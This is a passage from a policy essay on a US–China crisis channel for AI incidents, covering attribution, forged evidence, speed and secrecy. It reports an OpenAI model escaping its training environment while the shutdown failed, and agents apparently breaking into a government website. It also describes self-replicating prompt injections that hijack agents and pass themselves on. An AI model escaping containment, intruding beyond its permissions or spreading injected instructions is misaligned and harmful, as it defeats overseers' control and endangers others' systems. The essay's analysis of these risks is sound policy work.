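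OpenAI says that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage. Such a sacrifice is convincing only if the recipient can see how large it is, and Beijing could not measure this one. The embarrassing details are better evidence. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's automatic shutdown had failed, and a company inventing a pause to look responsible would probably have chosen a more flattering story. OpenAI therefore probably did stop, but Beijing could learn nothing from this about other American developers or about what OpenAI would do next.

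Washington could have used a direct channel to pass on the announcement with more technical detail. It would have been vouching for a company it did not run, much as Johnson vouched for Israel on 10 June 1967. A promise about the length of the pause would have been even less reliable, because OpenAI had tied the end of the pause to its own tests.

Independent assessors might confirm a future pause more convincingly than OpenAI or the American government, if they could look at training records and publish freely. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would examine the company's safeguards from inside. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Beijing might also hesitate to rely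 on assessors who need an American company's permission for access.

### Technical interpreters and uncertain blame

Leaders in an AI crisis would need translators and also advisers who could explain what a message meant. OpenAI rated the September escape as less serious than its earlier incidents, but a minister without a good adviser could easily overreact to the message "A model escaped its training environment."

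Asia Society thinks that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand advanced models have little power and those in charge cannot evaluate a model. In Washington the expertise is mostly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body in the Commerce Department that has only voluntary agreements with developers. The White House pushed out the center's new leader in April 2026 after four days.

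The first AI talks between the two countries, in Geneva in 2024, went badly partly for this reason, although accounts differ on who attended. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, so the conversation drifted into trade. Asia Society blames generalist diplomats and security officials, including those on the American side. Either way, each delegation needed people who understood the technology and had the authority to speak about it.

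Even good experts may not know who is to blame. According to TechSpot, the research organization Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm it, and the department found no evidence that its site or databases had been harmed. The parties could not agree on what had happened, even though all of them were American.

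Attribution is harder across borders because almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them. If a Chinese model attacks an American network, its operator could be in any country. Karson and Koh would therefore keep disputes about attribution out of the AI channel and limit it to technical facts. This would let a government warn others without admitting responsibility, but the recipient will want to know who was responsible, and leaders would need to discuss that elsewhere.

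### Forgeries and fast-moving events

An attacker would struggle to forge a message on a well-encrypted line but could more easily forge the evidence around it, such as computer logs, a recording of an official, or a notice that seems to come from a company. Services Australia received a genuine notice from OpenAI in a public inbox and took four days after opening it to confirm the weakness it reported. A recipient who feared an attack might not wait that long.

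Files attached to an alert could also compromise the recipients' own AI systems. In September OpenAI reported that it had produced self-replicating prompt injections in simulated tests. These are hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent and make it pass them on to other agents. A file from a compromised system might carry such instructions, which could hijack an AI that officials used to translate or analyse it. OpenAI had seen no real-world effects, but officials would be wise to open these files on an isolated machine.

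Events may also move too fast for leaders to think them through. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an AI system in a third country that starts gathering money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China notices and calls Washington, and the two governments may have "only minutes" to act. Karson and Koh report that a call on the existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, which would be far too slow.

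In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours. Johnson took 72 minutes to answer Kosygin's first message in 1967, so two leaders could have had a brief exchange while the model was still running. Only people with access to the computers could have stopped it.

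Governments could agree in advance on what technical staff may do before anyone reaches a leader. Automating the shutdown of one's own system is much safer than automating an attack on somebody else's. An automatic plan to sabotage a rival would leave the rival's leaders as little time to explain as the German mobilization timetable left in 1914.

### Warnings that give something away

A useful warning often contains something the sender would rather keep secret. If an American AI agent has escaped through an unknown flaw in common software, Washington can help Beijing by describing the flaw, but the description would also give Beijing a way into every computer that still had it and show what American models can now do. The June executive order calls for a secret benchmark of cyber abilities for much the same reason.

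American policy already treats this knowledge as sensitive. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found many previously unknown weaknesses in software, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. An official who had helped keep Mythos from China would be reluctant to explain in an alert how a similar model had broken into a Chinese network.

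Accusations have the same difficulty. If Beijing warned Washington it knew an American project was near a breakthrough, it might reveal its spies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) advises the United States to state its red lines clearly while keeping its response options and intelligence sources secret. That is sensible for deterrence, but a rival may not believe an accusation without evidence.

Senders can sometimes leave the secret out of a message, as Johnson did with the *Liberty*'s intelligence mission. In an AI alert, a government could name the affected systems and say how to protect them without explaining how the agent got in. This would work less well if the only protection were a software fix, because skilled engineers can often work out the flaw from the fix.

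### False confidence

A channel could also make governments feel safer than they are. Leaders might take more risks with AI because they expect to be able to explain any accident, which is close to the Chinese objection about seat belts for speeding drivers. They might also take the channel as proof that somebody is managing the problem. Asia Society warns that if leaders endorse a dialogue without capable agencies behind it, the result is "a channel rather than a process".

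There is little evidence that a hotline makes leaders more reckless. Johnson and Kosygin had one in 1967 and still feared a clash, and AI companies have much stronger reasons to race than the existence of a telephone line. Ruhl argues that the danger of neglect is a reason to give hotlines more attention, so that both governments get used to using them. Karson and Koh point out that a voluntary channel costs little to set up. It would be worth having even if it helped in only a few accidents.

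The more serious worry is that officials with an AI incident channel may assume that a week without messages was a safe one. Australia heard nothing in the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, and a hotline to Washington would have been quiet too. The two governments could reduce this danger by telling each other how soon their companies must report an incident and which companies the rule covers. Each would then know roughly how far to trust a quiet line, but would still have to watch its own networks.
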